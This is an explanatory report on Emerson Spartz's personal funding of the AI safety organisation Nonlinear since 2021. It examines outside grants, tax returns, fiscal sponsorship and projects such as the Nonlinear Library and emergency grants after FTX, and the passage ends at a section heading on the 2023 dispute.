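# Emerson Spartz's personal funding of Nonlinear, an AI safety organisation, since 2021

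## Who is Emerson Spartz, and what is Nonlinear?

Nonlinear is a small organisation that researches, funds and starts projects meant to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Kat Woods, who had already co-founded several charities, and Emerson Spartz, an internet entrepreneur, launched it in March 2021 as the Nonlinear Fund. Spartz is usually described as its primary funder. Most of Nonlinear's funders, staff and critics belong to or work close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. So do many of the people who argued in 2023 over how Nonlinear had treated two former workers.

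Spartz describes Nonlinear as "an x-risk incubator" in his profile on the EA Forum, the EA movement's main discussion site. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Many people in the EA movement worry about this, and they see advanced AI as one of the main possible causes. An incubator in this sense helps founders start organisations by giving them ideas, money and mentoring.

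### MuggleNet and Dose

Spartz grew up in La Porte, Indiana. In 1999, aged 12, he built MuggleNet, a Harry Potter fan site, and he kept it going through his years at the University of Notre Dame. By July 2007, when the last novel came out, the site had up to 40 million visits a month, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Harry Potter spawns parallel internet world* (2007). *Emerson 2.0*, Johnson's (2010) profile for Notre Dame's business magazine, gives the same figure for page views, which would mean considerably fewer people, since one visitor opens many pages.

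MuggleNet made its money from advertising. Johnson puts its revenue at six figures a year, with a staff of four employees and more than 115 volunteers. In Business Insider's *How this 28-year-old turned a website he built when he was 12*, Spartz says it made "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" at the height of the Harry Potter craze, and for many years. That is revenue, before wages and hosting costs. There was also a book of predictions about the final Harry Potter novel, which sold more than 300,000 copies and spent half a year on the New York Times children's bestseller list, according to Notre Dame News's *Harry Potter web wizard becomes bestselling author*. Spartz's ownership of MuggleNet ended in early 2020.

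The larger business was Dose, which began in 2009 as Spartz Media and at one point ran about thirty joke and meme sites. It later concentrated on two, Dose.com and OMG Facts. Spartz told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that software picked out stories people seemed likely to share, and editors chose the best of them. He said the software then tried dozens of headlines on the same story to find the one that drew the most readers. Other people had usually written or filmed the material. The income came from "programmatic" advertising, in which an ad network automatically fills the space on a page as each visitor arrives.

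Spartz told Poynter that the two sites had 50 million visitors a month. The trade publication AdExchanger, in *Tribune Media Invests $25M In Dose Media To Make Native Ads Viral*, cited a figure of 17 million for October 2015 from the measurement firm comScore. The two figures may count different things, but only comScore's came from outside the company.

Dose still attracted investors. It raised $8 million in its first main round, according to AdExchanger, or $9.5 million across all its early rounds, according to the local news site LaPorteCounty.Life. It raised a further $25 million in December 2015. Pletz (2015), writing for Crain's Chicago Business, named the broadcaster Tribune Media as lead investor, alongside a fund affiliated with the head of a Chicago firm, Ronin Capital. Spartz's biography on his website still gives the total as "$35 million in funding".

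That $35 million doesn't measure Spartz's wealth, because venture capital goes to the company in return for shares, and a founder gets rich from it only by selling their own shares, during the funding round or later. Dose also had setbacks. By 2017 it had given up programmatic ads and was making videos and articles for brands such as Netflix and Sony because, as Spartz told AdExchanger for *Viral Publisher Dose Cut Off Programmatic And Placed Its Bet On Branded Content*, the viral bubble had burst. Facebook and Google no longer wanted to send readers elsewhere. A morning television show made with Tribune was due to start in six American cities that June, according to Next TV's *Tribune Launching Social-Driven Morning Show in Six Markets*. The Dallas station dropped it in September 2018, when Tribune laid off 68 people there, the Dallas Observer reported. I found no record of how much Spartz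 personally made from Dose, so any estimate of his net worth would be a guess.

### The launch post of March 2021

Woods announced Nonlinear on the EA Forum on 18 March 2021 in *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund*. The post is cited here as Kat Spartz (2021) because her account now shows that name. Nonlinear planned to have a team of analysts look for the most valuable things anyone could do for AI safety. It would then get the best of them done by making grants, advocating, requesting proposals, or starting the project itself.

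The research method came largely from Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for charities in global poverty and animal welfare that Woods had co-founded. Analysts list as many ideas as they can in a spreadsheet and fill in a column for each criterion, such as cost-effectiveness. They then look for evidence against each idea and compare the ones they haven't ruled out.

A request for proposals (RFP) is rather like a job advertisement for organisations. The funder publishes a goal, which may be as broad as reducing malaria in Uganda or as narrow as handing out 10,000 bednets in one district. Applicants reply with a plan, a budget and some reason to trust them. The funder interviews the strongest applicants, picks one, pays it to do the work and checks in anywhere from monthly to yearly. Woods liked RFPs because an ordinary grantmaker can choose only among existing projects, so a good idea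 that nobody is working on gets no funding. With an RFP, the funder can name the idea, offer up to $200,000 (in her example) and wait for a team to apply. She set no date for the first RFP.

The launch post also introduced the founders. It said Woods had co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, Charity Science Health, which works to raise vaccination rates in India, and Charity Science Outreach, set up to support other charities. She wrote that they had been funded by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. Spartz would help run Nonlinear part time while investing in start-ups. Jonas Vollmer, Spencer Greenberg, Alex Zhu, David Moss and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, would serve as advisers and vet ideas for ways they might backfire, but had no seat on a governing board. The post also advertised jobs, including openings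 for research analysts, a video editor for Miles, and an executive assistant who could work remotely or travel with Woods.

One commenter on *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund* thought that with these two founders it was "bound to have a positive impact". But the highest-scoring comment, with 85 against 71 for the post itself, was sceptical. In it, BrianTan pointed out that neither founder seemed to have a background in technical AI safety research, and asked how they expected to rank projects in a field they had not worked in. Woods replied that Nonlinear would stick to non-technical work for now, and that she was recruiting technical advisers. Asked for an example, she suggested an organisation that would find personal assistants for leading AI safety researchers, so that the few people already in the field could get more done, and BrianTan liked the idea.

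I think most readers of the thread would have noticed that it answers only part of the objection, since choosing which researchers deserve an assistant requires some view of whose research matters.

Another user, MichaelA, worried that an organisation seen as naive or slapdash might damage the reputations of everyone else working on AI risk. Woods answered that she lost sleep over doing accidental harm, and that the year before she had dropped a project because experts were uneasy about it, even though their reasons had not convinced her. A third commenter, jackmalde, thought Nonlinear would do better to take its ideas from established AI safety organisations and do the legwork for them. Woods said this was already part of the plan.

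Other questions got no answer in the thread. BrianTan asked how large the first year's grants would be, and andyljones asked what Nonlinear could do better than two existing grant programmes, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF funds work on humanity's long-term survival, largely with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

When the user riceissa asked who was paying for Nonlinear, Woods replied that "a donor", whom she did not name, was "funding everything". She hoped to raise money from others later, both for particular ideas and for general use. Nonlinear went on to receive grants from SFF and the Future Fund, a grant programme financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried that ended when his crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

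By then the organisation had dropped "Fund" from its name or was about to. Drew Spartz, Emerson's brother, who joined full time in April 2022 and appears in tax returns as Andrew, explained the change in a 2023 forum comment. He wrote that Nonlinear wanted to launch its own projects as well as fund other people's. The launch post had promised both, so the old name had only ever described half the plan. Drew added that Nonlinear had gone back and forth between AI safety and existential risk more generally.

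### Three legal homes

The founders first meant to run Nonlinear through Spartz Philanthropies, an inactive charity that Emerson had set up in 2018. In 2021 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, revoked the charity's tax exemption because it had not filed Form 990 for three years in a row. Form 990 is the public annual return on which US charities report their income, spending, officers and grants. Drew Spartz wrote that the IRS had overlooked Nonlinear's application for an extension, and that the accountant expected to win an appeal, which might take years. A lost extension could explain the last missing return, but it is harder to see how it explains the first two, although an inactive charity would have had little to report.

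Nonlinear took donations through a fiscal sponsor, Rethink Charity. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and holds donations for a project without charitable status, then passes the money on. Donors can claim the tax deduction because they give to the sponsor. Rethink Charity's former US executive director later confirmed the arrangement and called it a "Model C" sponsorship, in which the sponsor treats the project much like a grantee. Rethink Charity accepted the grants, paid them out against an agreed budget and monitored progress through Nonlinear's reports, but its board did not govern Nonlinear.

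The IRS was slow with the appeal, so Drew Spartz set up a new charity, Nonlinear Inc., in Indiana in 2022. Grantable's *Nonlinear Inc*, a profile compiled from Form 990 filings, shows that Rethink Charity paid Nonlinear Inc. $780,575 in two grants across 2022 and 2023. Those entries don't show who gave the money to Rethink Charity. Form 990 has a schedule for large donors, but the public version of Nonlinear Inc.'s schedule omits their names.

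Donor-advised funds hide the giver in a similar way. A donor pays money into an account at a charity, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends grants from it. The charity appears as the funder, and the donor's name need not be public. Grantable lists one grant to Nonlinear Inc. from such a charity, $30,000 from Vanguard Charitable in 2024.

Nonlinear Inc. reported in its 2024 return, which the data site Siviq republishes, that it shifted that year towards public awareness and education and away from direct support for technical research. The return lists three board members, all from one family. Drew is president and treasurer, working 40 hours a week for $30,000 a year. Emerson is an unpaid director working five hours a week, and their father, Thomas, is the unpaid secretary, working a tenth of an hour a week. Woods is not listed as a director or officer. Nonlinear Inc. reported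 that none of the three voting members was independent.

A family board is legal, and small charities often have one, but it weakens some of the usual checks. Under Nonlinear Inc.'s conflict-of-interest policy, a director with a personal stake in a decision must leave the room while the others discuss it and vote, but the others are always close relatives. The accounts also get little outside scrutiny. Drew supplies the financial statements, an outside accountant prepares the tax return from them, and Drew reviews the return before it goes to the IRS. No other director has to approve it, and Nonlinear Inc. reported no independent audit for 2024.

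## How much of Nonlinear's money came from Spartz?

Neither Emerson Spartz nor Nonlinear appears to have published the total he has given. In November 2022, a forum user asked where Nonlinear had found some money it was offering to give away, and Spartz's brother Drew replied that it came out of the operating budget. He named SFF, the Future Fund and "other private donors" as funders, "with Emerson Spartz donating six figures annually". Drew didn't say when the gifts began or which legal body received them.

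The description of Spartz as Nonlinear's main funder comes largely from Ben Pace's *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023). Pace, who had managed a shared office for people working on existential risk, spent 100 to 200 hours looking into complaints from two former Nonlinear workers. He wrote that Spartz "primarily funds the project" with wealth from Dose and from selling MuggleNet, but gave no amount. Pace warned readers that he had gone looking for negative information, and Nonlinear said it disputed 85 claims in the post. That bias probably matters less for a remark about funding, which isn't especially damning, and Pace had talked to the founders for three hours.

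A commenter on *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*, a November 2022 forum post, complained that organisations with a rich founder never have to earn anyone's trust because "they can just self-fund". The complaint fits Nonlinear well enough in 2021, when Woods said that a single unnamed donor was "funding everything". It was out of date by the time of the comment, because Nonlinear had persuaded several outside funders to support it.

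### Grants from outside

The largest outside grant came from Jaan Tallinn. For its round in the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists $599,000 from him for Nonlinear's general support, with Rethink Charity as the receiving charity. Only two organisations on the list got more.

In that round, five SFF recommenders each estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and revised their estimates as they talked. Tallinn entered how far he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software combined the two sets of judgements into suggested amounts, which he could adjust. SFF designed the process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so a large grant doesn't mean that all five liked Nonlinear. Recommenders could publicly disown a grant they objected to. None did so for Nonlinear, though at least one did for another organisation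 in the round.

Nonlinear doesn't appear again in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants, which runs through the main round of 2026. The list includes only successful applicants, so Nonlinear may have applied again and been rejected, or it may have stopped applying.

The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki put the Future Fund's support for Nonlinear at $250,000 as of July 2022, citing the fund's grants page. The money seems to have come with conditions, since Drew Spartz wrote that the giveaway he was discussing fell outside what the Future Fund had paid for. Nonlinear had probably not spent all of it when FTX collapsed. That November, Nonlinear offered emergency grants of under $10,000 to people who had lost Future Fund support, and said it hadn't decided whether spending Future Fund money was ethical or legal. It said it would pay for the emergency grants from other sources, including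 "our own personal money" and gifts from people who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate. It didn't say how much of the personal money was Emerson Spartz's.

Pace also mentions $100,000 raised from FTX for a project that one of the former workers, Alice, was setting up at Nonlinear. It isn't clear whether this was part of the $250,000 or in addition to it.

Open Philanthropy's *Nonlinear Fund Personal Assistant Hiring Agency* records the third grant, $15,000 towards a new agency that would find personal assistants for people in the EA movement. Pace dates the grant to January 2022. Woods had suggested much the same idea in the launch thread ten months earlier.

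The three grants total $864,000. To match that by the end of 2022, Spartz would have had to give an average of $432,000 a year in Nonlinear's first two years. If he gave $100,000 a year, he supplied about 19% of the combined total from him and the grants, and if he gave $500,000 a year, about 54%. Drew's "six figures annually" could therefore mean that Spartz was the main funder or a fairly minor one.

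### Costs paid from Spartz's own account

Pace reports that in 2022 Spartz provided much of his support directly rather than as gifts to the charity. According to Pace, the money that supported Alice, Chloe, Woods and Drew came from Spartz's personal funds. The group lived and travelled together, moving to a new rented house once or twice a month, and Spartz covered food, rent and travel.

Payments like these don't appear in a charity's tax return. If Spartz pays a month's rent with his own card, the charity has neither received nor spent anything. Nonlinear Inc.'s 2022 return, which Siviq republishes, fits Pace's account. Nonlinear Inc. reported that Drew and Emerson Spartz each worked 20 hours a week that year, but it reported no spending on wages, rent or travel. This is weak evidence, because Drew set up Nonlinear Inc. during 2022 and Rethink Charity could have paid some of the earlier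 bills.

Woods told Pace that Chloe's package was worth the equivalent of $75,000 a year, with $1,000 a month in cash and the rest in living costs. Chloe doubts that it was worth so much, and the two sides still disagree about her pay. As a rough guide, if each of the four people cost Spartz $75,000 a year, and he supported Woods and Drew for all of 2022 but Alice and Chloe, who both left by July, for about half of it, his total cost for 2022 would be $225,000. At half that rate, it would be $112,500.

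Either sum is six figures, so Drew may have meant these costs, wholly or partly, when he described his brother's giving, though "donating" would be an odd word for paying them. Some of the spending would also be hard to class as AI safety funding. Pace describes Woods as Spartz's partner, and Drew is his brother, so Spartz might have paid for some of their travel even if Nonlinear had never existed.

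By 2024 Nonlinear Inc. was paying for more itself. It reported $12,912 of travel that year, as well as Drew's salary.

### What Nonlinear Inc. received

The tax returns show more reliably how much money reached the charity. The table below lists the contributions Nonlinear Inc. reported, as republished by Siviq, and two named sources taken from Grantable. The last column shows what remains of the contributions after subtracting the money from those two sources.

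| Year | All contributions | Rethink Charity | Vanguard Charitable | No named source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $644,315 | $253,250 | – | $391,065 |
| 2023 | $717,872 | $527,325 | – | $190,547 |
| 2024 | $35,010 | – | $30,000 | $5,010 |
| Total | $1,397,197 | $780,575 | $30,000 | $586,622 |

The totals are safer than the individual years, since the charities may not all use the same accounting year.

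Nonlinear Inc. reported $35,010 in contributions for 2024, made up of a $30,000 grant from Vanguard Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds, and $5,010 of non-cash gifts. Even if Spartz was behind both, he gave the charity at most $35,010 that year, so "six figures annually" no longer described his gifts to it.

Nonlinear Inc. didn't need much from donors that year. It explained in its return that it was now mostly funding its own projects and had less need to raise outside money for other people's. It also had savings, with net assets of $908,913 at the start of 2024 and $756,116 at the end, enough for about three and a half years at that year's rate of spending. The organisation earned $29,568 from investments, almost as much as it received from donors.

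The $780,575 from Rethink Charity may include gifts from Spartz, but the three outside grants could account for all of it. Together they exceeded that amount, and SFF named Rethink Charity as the recipient of the largest. Rethink Charity may have passed on less than it received, since fiscal sponsors commonly keep a fee and it may have paid some of Nonlinear's bills first.

Nonlinear Inc. spent $651,427 from 2022 to 2024. Rethink Charity's grants alone would have covered that, with about $129,000 left over. If those grants were other funders' money, Spartz's claim to be the primary funder has to rest mainly on 2021 and on the costs he paid himself. He probably paid for nearly everything in 2021, but Nonlinear Inc. didn't exist then, so its returns don't cover that year.

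The remaining $586,622, or 42% of all contributions, has no named source. Spartz could have given more than $100,000 of it in both 2022 and 2023. The returns contain one clue about whether he did, in a calculation meant for a different purpose.

### The 2% calculation

American tax law treats publicly supported charities more leniently than private foundations, which typically depend on one person, family or company. A charity can qualify as publicly supported by showing that at least a third of its support comes from the public. To stop a single rich donor from passing as "the public", the IRS counts each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of the charity's total support over a period of up to five years. The charity adds up the excess from all its donors and subtracts it from its public support. Gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities count in full.

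In its 2024 return, Nonlinear Inc. reported total support of $1,440,539 since 2022, made up of contributions and investment income. The limit, two per cent of that total, was $28,811. A private donor who had given $50,000 over the three years would have added $21,189 to the amount above the limit.

Nonlinear Inc. reported that private donors' gifts exceeded the limit of $28,811 per donor by a combined $4,310. If one donor accounted for all of that excess, that donor gave about $33,100. So if the reported figure is right, Spartz's direct gifts to Nonlinear Inc. over three years came to no more than about $33,100. Had he given $100,000 in each of 2022 and 2023, the reported excess should have been at least $171,189.

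There are several ways to reconcile this with what Drew wrote. Spartz could have given through Rethink Charity, whose grants count in full regardless of who supplied the money, but little of that money could have been his. If all of Tallinn's $599,000 reached Nonlinear Inc. that way, only $181,575 of Rethink Charity's grants came from anyone else, or less than $100,000 a year over two years. The Future Fund's money may well have exceeded that amount. If Rethink Charity received and spent gifts from Spartz before Nonlinear Inc. existed, they would not appear in Nonlinear Inc.'s returns.

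If Spartz gave through a donor-advised fund, the calculation would also not count the money as his. However, charities that run such funds have to list their larger American grants in their own returns. Grantable found only the $30,000 from Vanguard Charitable, though it could have missed other grants.

A cut in Spartz's funding could explain 2024, but it can't explain why so little money appears for 2022, because Drew wrote in the present tense late that year.

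Direct payment of costs is better supported. It fits Pace's report and the absence of wages and travel from the 2022 return, and on the rough numbers above, it could reach six figures by itself.

However, it doesn't explain who gave the $586,622. If private donors gave all of it and only $4,310 was above the limit, there must have been at least 21 of them, most giving close to $28,811. That many large donations would be surprising for a charity that reported spending nothing on fundraising in 2022 or 2024. Other public charities may have given part of the money in grants that Grantable doesn't list, or the $4,310 may be wrong.

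### Late and inconsistent returns

An error is quite plausible, because the returns have other problems. In 2022 someone gave Nonlinear Inc. $30,038 in stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. The limit for a private donor that year was $12,886, so if the donor was private, Nonlinear Inc. should have reported an excess of $17,152. It reported zero. That would be correct if the donor was a public charity, but few charities make grants in stablecoin. Nonlinear Inc. also described the gift on the schedule for non-cash contributions but entered zero for non-cash contributions in the main part of the same return.

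The records for 2023 also conflict. Lucidodata, another site that republishes tax data, lists $10,000 in pay for Nonlinear Inc.'s top officer that year, but the 2024 return lists zero for all salaries and officers' pay in its previous-year column.

A careless entry in the 2% calculation would have had no consequences for Nonlinear Inc. in 2024, because it ticked a box for charities in their first five years, which don't yet have to pass the one-third test. No auditor was checking the calculation either.

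Nonlinear Inc. also filed late. Drew Spartz signed its 2022 return on 14 May 2025, two years after the ordinary deadline. In an attached request to waive the penalties, the company told the IRS that the delay was not due to wilful neglect and that it was now filing for 2022, 2023 and 2024, but it didn't explain the delay. So people arguing about Nonlinear's finances in the autumn of 2023 had no return from Nonlinear Inc. to look at.

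Nonlinear Inc. filed its 2024 return two days before the deadline. It had missed the previous two deadlines, and if it had missed a third in a row it could have lost its tax exemption, as Spartz Philanthropies had. Lucidodata lists no newer return, so any gifts Spartz has made to Nonlinear Inc. since the end of 2024 don't appear there yet.

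## What did Nonlinear's money pay for?

Nonlinear has spread its money over many small projects, some of which cost less because people worked on them for free. Ozy Brennan, a blogger who reviewed both sides of the 2023 dispute, found at least twelve to fourteen people who had worked for Nonlinear besides Woods and the two Spartz brothers. Many of them were unpaid. Pace had counted about seven, and Woods 21. Brennan thought the number depended on whether interns, volunteers and short-term contractors count as employees.

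Nonlinear has said little about what each project cost. Nonlinear Inc.'s tax returns give yearly totals but rarely show who received a grant or which project a payment was for.

### Incubation

In an undated fundraising pitch, Nonlinear said it wanted to launch "dozens of high impact charities". It argued that longtermism, the part of the EA movement most concerned with the far future, had plenty of money and talented people but too few charities to employ them. It estimated that only about a hundred people were working on AI safety, so one new organisation that brought in a hundred more would double the field.

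By late 2023 Nonlinear's incubator had probably produced three organisations at most, well short of dozens. Pace wrote that Alice was the only person who had been through it. Woods told Brennan that there had been five people: Alice, Alexandra Bos, and three at High Impact Recruiting, which finds staff for EA organisations. Brennan concluded that Pace was wrong, but three of Woods's five belonged to the same organisation.

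Nonlinear's spending on Alice is the best documented. Brennan calculated from figures Nonlinear published during the dispute that it was on course to spend $70,000 to $75,000 a year on her, or about $6,000 a month. The true cost was probably somewhat lower, because Nonlinear had included rent for rooms while Alice was staying elsewhere. Brennan also found that the columns in Nonlinear's figures didn't add up. According to Pace, the money spent on Alice came from Emerson Spartz.

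It isn't clear who paid for High Impact Recruiting. Open Philanthropy's $15,000 grant for a personal-assistant agency may have helped start it, since the two did similar work, but the grant is listed under a different name.

### The Nonlinear Library

The Nonlinear Library was a podcast that used text-to-speech software to read out posts from the EA Forum, other EA blogs, the more technical Alignment Forum, and LessWrong, a discussion site with many of the same readers. The EA Forum's *Nonlinear* page dates the launch announcement to 19 October 2021. Like Dose, the podcast relied largely on software to distribute material that other people had written.

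The software made it possible to publish many episodes. The Castbox page for the Nonlinear Fund's podcast, *The Nonlinear Library*, lists 4,976, or nearly five a day over about three years. Their subjects varied widely. Episodes from the last days of regular publishing, in September 2024, included one on an idea for a company that would insure businesses against mistakes by AI and another on chaos theory and trebuchets.

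Nonlinear then closed the Library because the forums had started their own audio channels. It said in its closing notice that new episodes would have no "counterfactual impact", meaning that listeners would now get the same thing without Nonlinear, which seems a good reason to stop.

It is harder to say how much good the Library had done by then. Castbox shows 22 subscribers and 6,866 plays, or fewer than two plays per episode, but most listeners may have used other podcast apps.

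The Library was probably cheap to run. Nonlinear Inc. reported spending only $6,366 on information technology in 2022 across all its projects, although Rethink Charity or Spartz could have paid other bills.

### Emergency grants after FTX

Nonlinear announced its emergency grants of under $10,000 on 13 November 2022, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. It modelled them on Fast Grants, which had funded Covid research at short notice. The application form took less than ten minutes to fill in.

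One forum user worried that recipients of the emergency grants might have to return the money. A bankruptcy court can sometimes recover payments that a failed company made before its collapse, and Nonlinear had taken money from the Future Fund. Drew Spartz replied that none of that money would go into the emergency grants. He also said that, after talking to lawyers and investors in distressed debt, he was less worried about such "clawbacks" than some people were, especially for very small grants. The same user asked whether the fall in crypto prices had hurt Emerson. Drew said it had, but that as far as he knew, his brother did not plan to slow his donations to Nonlinear.

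Nonlinear had a small budget, so it asked other donors to help. The blogger Scott Alexander put it in touch with a few dozen. With applicants' permission, Nonlinear then put their applications in an online database that about 30 donors could read. The donors discussed the applications in a shared chat and helped one another with background checks. Some, including Alexander, preferred to let Nonlinear decide where their money went, and others chose for themselves.

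Together they gave out roughly $500,000, according to Nonlinear's *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (2023), which doesn't give the number of recipients. If every grant was under $10,000, there were more than 50, but that limit applied to Nonlinear's original offer, and the other donors may have exceeded it.

Nonlinear estimated that sharing the applications with other donors had possibly raised ten times as much money, for four times as many people. On that estimate, it would have given out about $50,000 without them, so most of the $500,000 was probably not Nonlinear's own money.

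The joint effort may also explain part of the $586,622 that Nonlinear Inc. received from unnamed sources. If donors who left the decisions to Nonlinear also sent it the money to pass on, Nonlinear Inc. would have received a number of medium-sized private gifts, which is the pattern its 2% calculation suggests.

### The Nonlinear Network

In the spring of 2023 Nonlinear tried the same method on AI safety projects in general. It had talked to dozens of people who earned good salaries in order to donate, and many said they didn't know where to find projects. Applicants often knew of only one or two funders, and many gave up before starting because raising money seemed too hard.

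Applicants to the Nonlinear Network could paste in an application they had already written for another funder, even if they were still waiting for that funder's answer. They could ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to several million. Nonlinear collected applications until 24 May, a week later than planned, so that researchers could first meet the deadline for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Funders also had to apply to join. Each got access to a database of applications in the areas that interested them, such as forecasting or interpretability (the study of how AI systems work inside). If funders liked a project, they could contact the applicant directly or ask Nonlinear to help. They didn't have to respond to other applications, so nobody had to send or receive a rejection letter.

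Nonlinear had about 30 funders when it announced the Network on LessWrong. The figure in the web address of the EA Forum version is over 50, so more funders may have joined before the round closed.

Nonlinear stressed that it was only introducing people and would make no funding decisions. One LessWrong user still wanted an open-source tool that would prevent Nonlinear from influencing who applied to whom. The request was reasonable because whoever runs a shared database can affect which applications each funder sees, even without deciding who gets funded.

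A commenter on the EA Forum raised a more basic objection under the heading *How to prevent that projects with large downside risk get funded?* A harmful project that applies to a single fund has to get past that fund's reviewers, but if it applies to 50 funders who decide independently, only one of them has to misjudge it. If each has a 2% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

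In a reply in the thread, someone argues for persistence because funders reject people for all sorts of reasons, and even the best scientists and authors have to apply many times. The writer is apparently Woods, since the reply offers "Kat-points" to anyone who can find an article. This is a good argument for giving a sound project more chances, but a much weaker one for a dangerous project, because inconsistent reviewers also make mistakes in its favour. In practice funders can warn one another, as the emergency donors could in their shared chat, so the real risk should be lower than 64%.

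The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, published a summary of a talk Woods gave about the Network. The summary describes the first round as successful, but neither it nor Nonlinear's announcement gives the number of applicants or grants. The summary also describes the Network as the institute's own initiative, which is probably a mistake, since Nonlinear announced the Network and Drew Spartz's forum profile lists him as its founder.

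According to the summary, Woods planned to add matching and quadratic funding in later rounds. With ordinary matching, a large donor adds a fixed amount to every dollar that others give. Quadratic funding gives more matching money to projects with many donors. To find a project's total, the organiser takes the square root of each donation, adds the roots and squares the result. If one person gives $400, the total is $400, so the project gets nothing extra. If four people give $100 each, the roots add up to 40 and the total is $1,600, of which the matching fund pays $1,200. When the fund is too small to pay every project in full, the organiser scales the payments down.

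Quadratic funding would partly answer the objection about harmful projects, because a project with only one donor gets no matching money. That donor could still pay for the project alone, though, and one person posing as four could collect the $1,200.

Money that a funder sent directly to an applicant would not pass through Nonlinear Inc.'s accounts. Any grants that resulted from the Network are therefore mostly separate from those on Nonlinear Inc.'s tax returns, and are not evidence of how Nonlinear used Emerson Spartz's money.

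### Guests

Nonlinear also supported researchers by hosting them. According to Brennan, an average of seven people lived in the group's rented houses. Five were Nonlinear's own people when everyone was there, leaving room for about two guests at a time. Some guests were friends or relatives, but people working on AI safety had priority. Woods described inviting people to travel with the group as "one of the highest ROI things you can do", meaning one of the best returns on money or effort.

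Any figure for the cost of hosting guests is a rough guess. Nonlinear spent around $2,000 a month on Chloe's rent, about a third of what it spent on her. At that rate, two guests would have cost about $48,000 over a year, before food and outings. The extra cost would have been much lower if the houses had spare bedrooms anyway. Based on Pace's account of the group's finances, Spartz probably paid most of the cost.

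The results are even harder to value. A week of conversation with other researchers can change what someone works on, or it can just be a pleasant holiday. To find out which it was, someone would have to ask the guests later what they had done differently and compare them with similar researchers who had stayed at home.

### Prizes

Brennan lists prizes among Nonlinear's typical projects and says most were for writing particular blog posts. According to his profile, Drew Spartz founded Superlinear, Nonlinear's prize project. In one comment, he says Nonlinear paid for another project through a bounty, a sum offered in advance to whoever completes a piece of work.

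Prizes and bounties suit a funder who can recognise good work but can't tell beforehand who will produce it. The funder pays only for results, so people who enter and lose have worked for nothing, and anyone who needs an income while doing the work may not be able to enter.

Nonlinear Inc. was still paying prizes in 2024. In its return for that year, which Siviq republishes, it mentions public contests for essays and book reviews on educational topics. It reported a combined $92,586 for prizes and payments to designers, consultants and programmers, so the amount spent on prizes alone isn't public.

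### Grants on the tax returns

Nonlinear Inc. gave away $402,402 between 2022 and 2024, or 62% of everything it spent.

| Year | Grants | Other spending | Total spending | Grants as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $53,685 | $6,387 | $60,072 | 89% |
| 2023 | $301,578 | $72,402 | $373,980 | 81% |
| 2024 | $47,139 | $170,236 | $217,375 | 22% |
| Total | $402,402 | $249,025 | $651,427 | 62% |

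Nearly all the 2022 money went to Europe. The return that Siviq republishes lists $42,883 to organisations there and $10,677 to four individuals, an average of about $2,700 each. One or more people in the United States received the remaining $125. The grants to the four Europeans are small enough to have been emergency grants, but the return doesn't include their dates or the recipients' names.

The 2023 grants make up three quarters of the total. Grantable lists three separate grants that year, worth $34,410 together. At least one seems to have gone to a recipient in Wilmington, Delaware, but the profile doesn't name the recipients. The other $267,168 probably went to individuals, to organisations abroad, or in small amounts to American organisations. A charity has to name any American organisation it gives more than $5,000, but it doesn't have to name individuals, and the public form leaves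 out the names of foreign organisations. Some of the money may have been emergency funding that Nonlinear Inc. paid out after the new year.

In 2024 Nonlinear Inc. gave $40,999 to individuals in the United States, including $35,000 shared by two people. It gave its remaining grant money, $6,140, to Niagara University, a Catholic university in New York State, but listed that grant as foreign on one page of its tax return.

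The stated purposes of the grants also give little detail about what the money paid for. For 2022, Nonlinear Inc. wrote that its foreign grants were meant to improve "health, education, and economic development outcomes". It described the Niagara grant as raising public awareness of "pressing global challenges". Neither description mentions AI, although Rethink Charity had marked both of its grants to Nonlinear Inc. as being for AI safety, according to Grantable.

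A donor couldn't tell from these returns whether their gift had paid for AI safety work. That doesn't prove the money went to the wrong place. Small charities often use vague standard wording on their returns, and someone who prepares three years' returns at once has little reason to write a new description for each grant.

The returns also don't link any grant to a particular donor. Once several people's gifts are in the same bank account, it makes little sense to ask whose money paid for which grant. Spartz could also have helped indirectly, since every bill he paid himself left Nonlinear more money for other things.

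### The change of direction in 2024

Nonlinear Inc. reported that it moved away from technical research in 2024, which implies that it had been supporting some. Woods had said in 2021 that Nonlinear would stick to non-technical work for the time being, so this support must have begun later, perhaps through the emergency grants.

The spending figures are consistent with the change. Grants fell by 84% from 2023 to 2024, while all other spending more than doubled. The end of the emergency funding may explain part of the fall, because 2023 was probably an unusual year.

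Nonlinear Inc.'s largest expense in 2024 was the $92,586 for contractors and prizes. It also spent $20,724 on information technology and $13,171 on lawyers, on top of Drew's salary and the travel. It classed 28% of the year's spending as management costs, up from 11% in 2022. Some increase was likely, since it had reported no salaries, legal fees or travel in 2022.

Nonlinear Inc. mainly funded its own projects that year, but didn't name them. The essay and book-review contests were presumably among them, and the Library kept running until September. Neither seems to need many designers or programmers, so there was probably other work too.

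At the end of 2024, Nonlinear Inc. had not spent 54% of its income since 2022. It started that year with $647,328 in securities and ended with none, while its cash rose from $230,023 to $724,078.

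## How did the 2023 dispute affect Nonlinear's funding?

The dispute hurt Nonlinear's reputation among its most likely funders, but there is little direct evidence that it cost Nonlinear money. SFF, the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy had all made their grants before the first public complaint, and no funder appears to have announced afterwards that it was pulling out. Much of the dispute was about money, including the $1,000 a month that Spartz paid two workers and a project budget of up to $250,000.

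### From a forum comment to a 200-page appendix

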